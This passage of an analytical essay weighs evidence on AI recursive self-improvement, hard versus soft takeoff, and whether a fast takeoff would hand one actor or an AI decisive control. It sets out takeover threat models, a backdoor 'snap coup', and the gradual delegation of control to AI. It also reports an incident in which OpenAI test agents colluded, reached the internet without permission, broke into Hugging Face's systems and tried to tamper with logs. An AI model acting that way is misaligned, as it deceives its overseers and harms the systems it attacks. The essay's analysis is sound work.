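All three indexes depend on tests that a computer can mark. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that this makes the models look more capable than they are, because developers now train them on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. Better scores then reflect real improvement in programming and mathematics, but they are poor evidence that the models are getting better at deciding what to study.

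AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a direct test of that ability. The researchers, most of them at Princeton, chose two AI papers that had not yet been published and asked their authors to write down the main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on those questions, without access to the papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

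The agents proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but dropped them quickly after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. Their own automated reviews found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

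Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own solutions in mind and knew that a machine had written the papers. Still, the failures are specific and match what OpenAI's researchers say about their agents' lack of judgement. They suggest that the present speed-up depends on human judgement. They do not refute METR's estimate, because Anthropic's staff supply that judgement and let AI do the rest.

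### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam published his calculation in September 2026, six weeks before METR's assessment. He accepts that AI is helping to improve AI, and asks whether even a fully autonomous loop would run away. He argues that real research is harder than the benchmarks on which AI does well, so high scores lead to much smaller practical gains. He also argues that ideas get harder to find, so keeping progress at its present pace takes exponentially more resources, and companies may need better AI just to maintain that pace. Using an economic model and OpenAI's data, he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away.

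Suppose a company must triple its research effort every year to keep its models improving at a constant rate. If it stops hiring and AI triples what each researcher gets done, the researchers will feel that their work has been transformed, but the models will improve no faster than they did last year. OpenAI's figures look rather like this example.

Yudkowsky's k must reach 1 for the loop to sustain itself, so a loop 5 to 10 times too weak has a k of 0.1 to 0.2. An improvement made by people would then lead to a second one a tenth to a fifth as large, which would lead to a third smaller by the same ratio, and so on. Together, these later improvements would add only 11 to 25 percent to the original gain.

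Naam wrote that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR, which had access to unreleased models, found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. This finding conflicts less directly with his main estimate, because METR measured progress while the company's computing power was still growing. AI could double the pace under those conditions and still be unable to keep progress going if that growth stopped. Testing Naam's number would require measuring how fast the models improve with a fixed stock of chips and no new staff, which no company has tried.

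Whether a chart shows acceleration also depends on what its vertical axis measures. If the longest task that AI can complete goes from one hour to two, four and eight hours at equal intervals of time, the trend curves sharply upwards when plotted in hours but is a straight line when plotted in doublings. The test for a takeoff is whether the doublings come faster over time. Epoch AI measured task length in doublings and still found strong evidence of acceleration, both in that measure and in two of the three others it examined.

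Naam has argued against a hard takeoff since at least 2010, so he has a public position to defend, but he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same year's evidence. Salvaggio reports that Patel predicted in November that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "a couple of months away", and that AI would at least match the best experts in every field by 2030. AI has already improved this suddenly in mathematics. It reached gold-medal scores in a school competition in July 2025, and sixteen months later the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, in a proof certified by the Lean community. AI could similarly go from contributing few of the original ideas in AI research this year to contributing most of them next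 year.

The comparison with mathematics is weak in one respect. Because a computer can check every step of a proof, an AI can try thousands of arguments and keep the one that works. That is much harder when each attempt is a costly training run and people disagree about what counts as success. Some AI research does resemble mathematics in this way, such as making a fixed piece of code run faster. Patel's dates also describe something closer to a soft takeoff than a hard one. If AI matches the best AI researchers in early 2027 and the best experts in every other field in 2029 or 2030, that step alone will have taken two or three years.

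### One doubling or many

Suppose a company used to make one unit of progress a year, and its pace has just doubled. The pace may now stay at two units a year, as it would if AI had sped up a fixed set of research tasks once. Or it may keep doubling every year, because each better model speeds up research again. The following table shows how many units the company would complete in each case.

| Time since the pace doubled | The pace stays doubled | The pace doubles again every year |
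|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 2 |
| 2 years | 4 | 6 |
| 3 years | 6 | 14 |
| 4 years | 8 | 30 |

A single jump and a lasting doubling of the pace are identical after one year, and METR's assessment covers about one year of faster progress. Its finding that AI caused most of the acceleration doesn't show which one is happening, since a new tool can cause a single jump. Even a lasting doubling would not be enough for a hard takeoff unless the rise in AI capability was already going to be short, since a rise that takes three years at the old pace would still take 18 months.

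There is some evidence for a single jump. According to thezvi, someone looking only at Anthropic's released models can argue that progress leapt once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Epoch AI traces the acceleration in its data to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The arrival of a new kind of model could raise the rate of progress once without raising it further.

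The successive estimates from Anthropic's own models are at least 1.5 times the old pace in the document for Opus 5.5, 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5, and 1.9 from METR. Each is an estimate of the average pace since about October 2025, and all three fall within METR's confidence interval, which is too wide to show whether the average really rose. If it did rise as newer models were added to the data, the newest models must have come faster than the average, which would favour continuing acceleration.

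Averages can also mislead by combining things that grow at different speeds. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so growth in the total speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it, even if neither company accelerates, and stops speeding up once Anthropic dominates. A capability index could behave the same way if the tasks on which AI improves fastest gradually came to dominate the score.

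To tell a single jump from continuing acceleration, researchers would need to measure the rate of progress over several successive periods of equal length. Rates of 2, 2 and 2 times the old pace would mean the jump was over, while 2, 3 and 4.5 would mean progress was still accelerating. Researchers would have to date each model by when its training finished, because a company can delay a release for months. They would also need new, harder tasks as the old ones ran out. Anthropic said in August that its most concrete tests were already ceasing to register improvements.

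Rising rates would still not show that AI was responsible, since a company might be buying chips faster. The same reports would need to include computing power and staff for each period. A better method would be to repeat METR's 2025 experiment with every new generation of models, randomly choosing which research projects could use the newest AI. If the advantage grew from one generation to the next, AI would be speeding up its own development more each time. It would also help to measure how long each generation takes, as Ord proposed. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models within about four months, but it is not clear from those dates how much each one helped to build the next.

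Measuring over shorter periods would give earlier but less reliable warning. If each reading of an index has a fixed margin of error, halving the time between two readings doubles the uncertainty in the rate. METR's interval already ran from 1.5 to 2.8 with a full year of data, so quarterly figures from one company would be mostly noise. By late 2027 there should be a second year to compare with the first. If the pace is then four times the old one, a single jump in 2025 or 2026 would be hard to accept as the explanation. A pace still at twice the old one would be strong evidence against a self-reinforcing loop.

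## Whether a hard takeoff would settle the outcome

Hardly any surveys include a question about whether a hard takeoff would settle who or what controls the future, so nobody knows what most researchers think. The case that it would settle this is based on arguments, scenarios and a few facts about how fast rivals catch up.

### Bostrom's argument for a single winner

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a fast takeoff would probably give one project a decisive strategic advantage over all others. The argument needs four premises:

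1. The takeoff is short compared with the gap between the leading project and its nearest rival.
2. The leader keeps its lead until the takeoff is over.
3. The leader can turn capable AI into power over the rest of the world.
4. The leader uses that power before anyone catches up.

Only the first premise is about speed. If the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader would finish a three-month rise from human-level to far superhuman AI before the rival began, but the two would go through most of a three-year rise at the same time. Someone certain of a hard takeoff can still reject the conclusion by doubting that the leader could keep its lead, turn it into power, or be willing to use that power.

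The winner of a hard takeoff could be a company or government whose AI obeys it, or an AI that obeys nobody. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, sort experts' public statements partly by which of these outcomes they predict. One camp expects the first actor with superintelligent AI to overpower all others. A second expects humanity to lose control of the AI, and probably to die out. These two camps expect AI to advance about equally fast but disagree mainly about whether its makers could control it. A third, looser camp thinks AI will take over much human work but leave states and markets recognisable.

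Amadori and colleagues add that "virtually all experts" who think superintelligence will soon be feasible agree that people will not be able to control it if developers build it before they can make it share their goals. The paper relies on quotations rather than a poll, and its authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and Conjecture, an AI safety company. The agreement they describe is also only about what would happen if developers failed to solve this problem, and some of the people quoted expect them to solve it.

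### What a six-month lead is worth

If two companies improve their AI along the same curve and one is six months ahead, the ratio between their AIs' capabilities depends on how fast both are improving.

| Time AI capability takes to double | How many times more capable the leader's AI is |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 3 months | 4 |
| 1 month | 64 |

If one company stays the same amount of time ahead of another, a lead that hardly matters when capability doubles every year becomes enormous when it doubles every month.

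According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect one actor to dominate think that once AI does the research, any gap can only grow. Suppose two companies' software can each double in capability ten times, once a month, before reaching the limits of their chips, and one company starts six months after the other. The leader is 64 times ahead when its rival starts, and the ratio stays at 64 while both double monthly. It would grow if the doublings kept getting shorter, and it shrinks when progress slows. Here the leader reaches its limit after ten months, and the ratio then halves every month until the two are level after sixteen. A lead like this settles the outcome only if the leader does something in those sixteen months that its rival can't undo.

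Being 64 times ahead also doesn't make a company 64 times as powerful. If the number measures how efficiently the software uses chips, the leader can run 64 times as many AI workers on the same chips, and a rival with 64 times as many chips can match it. If it measures how well the AI thinks, no one knows how to convert it into factories, soldiers or votes. And the government of the country where the company is based can still use its police against the company, even if the government's own AI is far behind.

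### Leaks, copies and rivals

Leads in AI are currently short. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that openly available models lag the best closed ones by four months. The real gap is larger if companies hold back their best systems, as half of Field's interviewees with a clear view expected. But a takeoff would have to be very fast to finish within a lead of a few months.

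A rival can also close the gap by theft. A training run that costs billions of dollars produces a set of numbers, called weights, that fits on a few hard drives. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that if American companies soon train an AI that can replace their researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

Stealing a model once may not be enough to keep up, though. If capability doubles every month, a copy stolen three months ago is only an eighth as capable as the leader's current model. The thief can use the copy to do its own research, but needs chips to run it. In a fast takeoff, rivals would have to keep stealing, or have enough computing power to match the leader's pace once they had caught up.

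A leader may also deliberately give up part of its lead. A company that is six months ahead can spend four of them testing whether its AI is safe and still finish first, while one that is two weeks ahead can't. People who worry about both kinds of settled outcome therefore face a trade-off. Close competition makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it also gives every company a reason to skip the tests that might prevent an AI from taking control.

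### From capability to power

People who imagine a takeoff imagine different results. In October 2026, at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's working group tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The suggestions ranged from fixing security holes in computer networks to making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) concludes that the members had quite different outcomes in mind, and describes three levels.

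At the lowest level, AI becomes vastly better at what it already does, such as hacking and proving theorems, but affects the physical world only through existing connections. At the next level, it runs factories and robots and builds more of them. At the highest level, it understands the world in ways people can't follow, so asking them for feedback would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Conitzer doubts that anyone has worked out which level a real takeoff would reach.

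The lowest level would not obviously give one company control over everyone else. Conitzer quotes Anthropic playing down the immediate effects of recursive self-improvement on industry, society and markets. The company wrote that more intelligence can't make elections happen earlier than the constitution allows. Max More made a similar point about slow human institutions. An actor that wants to dominate the world with robots or new weapons has to build them first, and chip factories and shipyards take years to build.

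The usual reply is that the leader could begin with things that already exist. Chan and colleagues fear that cyberattacks could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. They also write that somebody with secret access to the best AI might use it to persuade key decision-makers. Neither method requires waiting for new factories to be built. But persuading a few officials or shutting down a power grid is a long way from governing a hostile country. For that, the leader would need people to carry out its orders, or enough machines to do without them.

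### Nuclear weapons, sabotage and the choice to start

Nuclear deterrence is the hardest obstacle to domination by one state. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads on submarines, and the leader's AI designs defences that stop 95 percent of them. Ten warheads would still get through, and few governments would accept that risk. Amadori and colleagues describe two ways people expect superintelligence to overcome deterrence: much better missile defences, and cyberattacks that completely disable a rival's ability to retaliate. Either would have to work almost perfectly the first time, against weapons designed to survive a surprise attack. A sufficiently capable AI might manage that, but we can't predict when from models of how fast software improves.

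Nuclear weapons don't deter a rival from growing richer. A country whose economy doubled every year could become dominant without attacking anyone, and other countries would have no obvious moment to threaten war. But becoming dominant this way would take years, during which rivals could copy the technology or buy its products.

Rivals might also act before the lead becomes decisive. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of such a lead could give states a reason to take or threaten pre-emptive action. Data centres are large and depend on power lines and cooling, so a frightened government could attack them with malware or missiles. But sabotage works only if the government notices the takeoff in time, and a takeoff that lasts a few weeks inside a secretive company might be over before outsiders knew about it. The belief that a takeoff would give a decisive advantage is dangerous even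 if it is false, because a state might go to war to prevent domination that would never have happened.

States or companies could also agree not to start recursive self-improvement. Conitzer models this as a two-player game. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it, and each process started does expected damage d to both players. If d is 3/4, each player gains 1/4 by starting, whatever the other does. But if both start, each ends up with −1/2 instead of the 0 they would get if neither did, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. If d is 1/4, both players gain from starting. If d is 3/2, starting is a mistake even for a purely self-interested player.

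The game changes if the second process adds no damage to the first, for instance because either every such AI would destroy humanity or none would. With d at 3/2, both players do best if neither starts. If one starts, the other might as well follow, since it will suffer the damage anyway and can get the benefit too. This is the familiar argument for building the AI because a rival will build it regardless. The argument only works if the rival really would, which is why Conitzer thinks the players should be able to coordinate on the safer choice.

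Even an actor with a decisive advantage might not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use that position to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. The precedent is weakened because the American arsenal was small at first and a war would have been terrible. Bostrom thought doubts and internal disagreements would restrain an AI less than they restrain a human organisation.

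It is also unclear who "the leader" would be. Once a government understands what a company has built, it may take charge of the project. Amadori and colleagues also describe a possible "snap coup", in which an engineer or hacker hides a backdoor in the AI and uses it to seize power from the state that thought it had won. Six of Field's interviewees raised concerns about concentration of power without being asked. A coup would settle the outcome as firmly as one state's victory over the others, but nobody could predict the winner from the order in which the companies finished.

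### If the AI takes control

Most of these obstacles apply to people who want to dominate other people, and they offer less protection against an AI with its own aims. Copying a model shares its maker's advantage with rivals, but it also gives a disobedient AI more computers to run on. Nuclear weapons can deter a government by threatening its cities, but they can't easily deter software running in both sides' data centres.

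Such an AI would not need to belong to the leading project, either. If three companies train their systems by similar methods, all three might end up with AIs that pursue the wrong goals, even if no company is ahead. The important gap is then between AI and people. A hard takeoff would widen it very quickly and leave little time to discover the problem.

This route leads to a settled outcome only if the AI has goals its makers don't share and can keep them from correcting it. Chan and colleagues cite an incident from 2026 as a warning. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. The incident is good evidence that present safeguards fail and that agents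 can cooperate against their instructions, but much weaker evidence that agents would try to hold on to power, since these were pursuing an assigned task, and people did find out and investigate.

### *AI 2027* and the dates of its authors

The best-known scenario of a hard takeoff is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo and his colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people.

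*Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, summarises the plot. In 2027, coding agents begin to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes human level around mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The American government draws the AI companies closer, treating them rather like defence contractors. China steals the weights of the leading American model and stays close behind, and an arms race follows.

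The scenario describes a hard takeoff but does not follow Bostrom's route to a single human winner, because the takeoff lasts about as long as the leader's lead over slower rivals, and theft removes most of the lead over China. In the "race" ending, the AI still settles the outcome by making the world safe for itself and wiping out humanity. The "slowdown" ending is more hopeful, though it starts from roughly the same premises. Even the scenario's writers therefore did not think that a hard takeoff alone determined the outcome.

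They have changed their dates several times. When they published the scenario in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Kokotajlo said events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and gave a new date of "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

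METR's report on Anthropic caused the largest change. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. By this they mean that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They calculate that the 1.7-fold speed-up implied by METR's figures puts Anthropic about five months ahead of the scenario. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance.

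Lifland and colleagues' new forecast combines several methods, most of which give a date between early 2027 and mid-2028. Much of it is based on Anthropic's data and METR's reading of that data, so the methods are less independent than they look. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses mainly data from OpenAI and Google and reaches the opposite conclusion. He finds that the tasks AI can reliably complete in real research are far shorter than the scenario implied, and that at OpenAI their length grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicted. Anthropic may be ahead of the other two companies, or the two analyses may measure different things.

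The Independent quotes Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience, calling the scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, rejected the timeline but told the newspaper that no expert really disagrees that AI could be humanity's last technology if people don't work out how to make it safe. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun seems to disagree, as Amadori and colleagues list him as putting the risk of extinction at zero.

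Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would make no sense if they thought the outcome was already fixed. Lifland has also said he is very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months. An OpenAI employee quoted by thezvi complained that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. People who agree with Lifland's statement may therefore expect different outcomes.

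### "The window for action may close"

In September 2026, Chan and 21 co-authors, including Hinton and Bengio, published the most prominent recent statement on what an intelligence explosion might settle. They focus on an explosion driven by software alone.

They see three dangers. AI might develop faster than society can adapt. People might lose control of it, because they would take less part in AI research and lose the expertise to notice mistakes. And one actor might escape the checks that states, companies and branches of government now impose on one another. They argue that those checks work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. In the longer run, a government that had automated its work would need the cooperation of fewer people to seize or keep power.

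Chan and colleagues end the paper's final section by warning that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close". But they also list several reasons, besides the time it takes to build supply chains, why the window might stay open. AI could become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so in general. Rivals could obtain the technology soon enough to preserve a balance of power, and AI might help defenders more than attackers in some areas. They also propose limits on how fast capabilities may grow and ways to pause particular research projects inside data centres. These measures would be pointless if nobody could intervene after the explosion began.

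News reports can make the paper sound more certain than it is. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, writes that, according to the paper, self-improving AI "will" create an explosion, though he later adds that its authors consider one far from certain. The paper's title is a question that begins with "What if".

The paper's 22 signatures don't show what most researchers believe. People chose to join because they thought the subject urgent, and nobody counted those who would have declined. Two of its authors, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, also wrote the main estimates of how a software explosion might work, so the paper is not an independent check on those estimates. The list of names does show that the worry has spread well beyond the forums where Yudkowsky argued for it, to senior people at companies that would have commercial reasons to play it down.

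### Settling the outcome slowly

A slower takeoff could also settle the outcome. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a soft takeoff. A lead measured in months becomes more valuable as progress speeds up, whether or not the takeoff is sudden.

Chan and colleagues provide numbers for testing this. They calculate how fast AI software might improve if AI did all the research and computing power did not hold it back. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 76 percent as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months. Suppose one company starts on this path four months before another. It is about 1.8 times ahead when the second company starts, and about 24 times ahead by the time it completes its own ninth doubling. The ratio grows 13-fold even though 17 months is longer than most people mean by a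 hard takeoff.

A slower takeoff gives rivals more time to steal, copy, catch up or call in their governments. It also gives the leader more time to build factories and robots, so it weakens one part of Bostrom's argument and strengthens another. Which effect is larger depends on how well the leader can keep secrets, which the models of self-improvement leave out.

People might also hand over control gradually. Amadori and colleagues describe a path on which companies and armies delegate more and more decisions to AI because they fear falling behind competitors that do so. Keeping a person formally in charge may not help much. Conitzer asks whether a judge who sees that an opaque computer program rates a defendant as "high-risk" will ever go against it. Over twenty years, a government could give up its power in practice without making any decision that looked irreversible at the time.

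Christiano is the clearest example of someone who did not expect a hard takeoff but now fears a settled outcome. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) quotes him telling an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards AI for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to cheat. According to thezvi, he also expects very rapid progress soon, so his warning isn't evidence that he expects a slow route to takeover. But an AI could learn to cheat whether its abilities took five months or five years to become superhuman.

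Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that, at the current steady pace, AI will be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. In three years it went from failing to add two numbers reliably to solving problems no mathematician had solved, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. He also doubts that smooth progress in AI would have smooth effects, because companies tend to adopt a technology in a rush once it becomes good enough to pay for itself.

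Smith thinks that if an explosion is possible, slowing AI down would only delay it. Halving the rate of progress would move it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. But he also writes that if progress is steady, a slowdown might give safety research time to catch up, whereas in an explosion the AI would outpace that research at once. If he is right about that, the speed of takeoff matters a great deal even if both paths end in godlike AI, because it determines whether people have time to influence the AI's goals.
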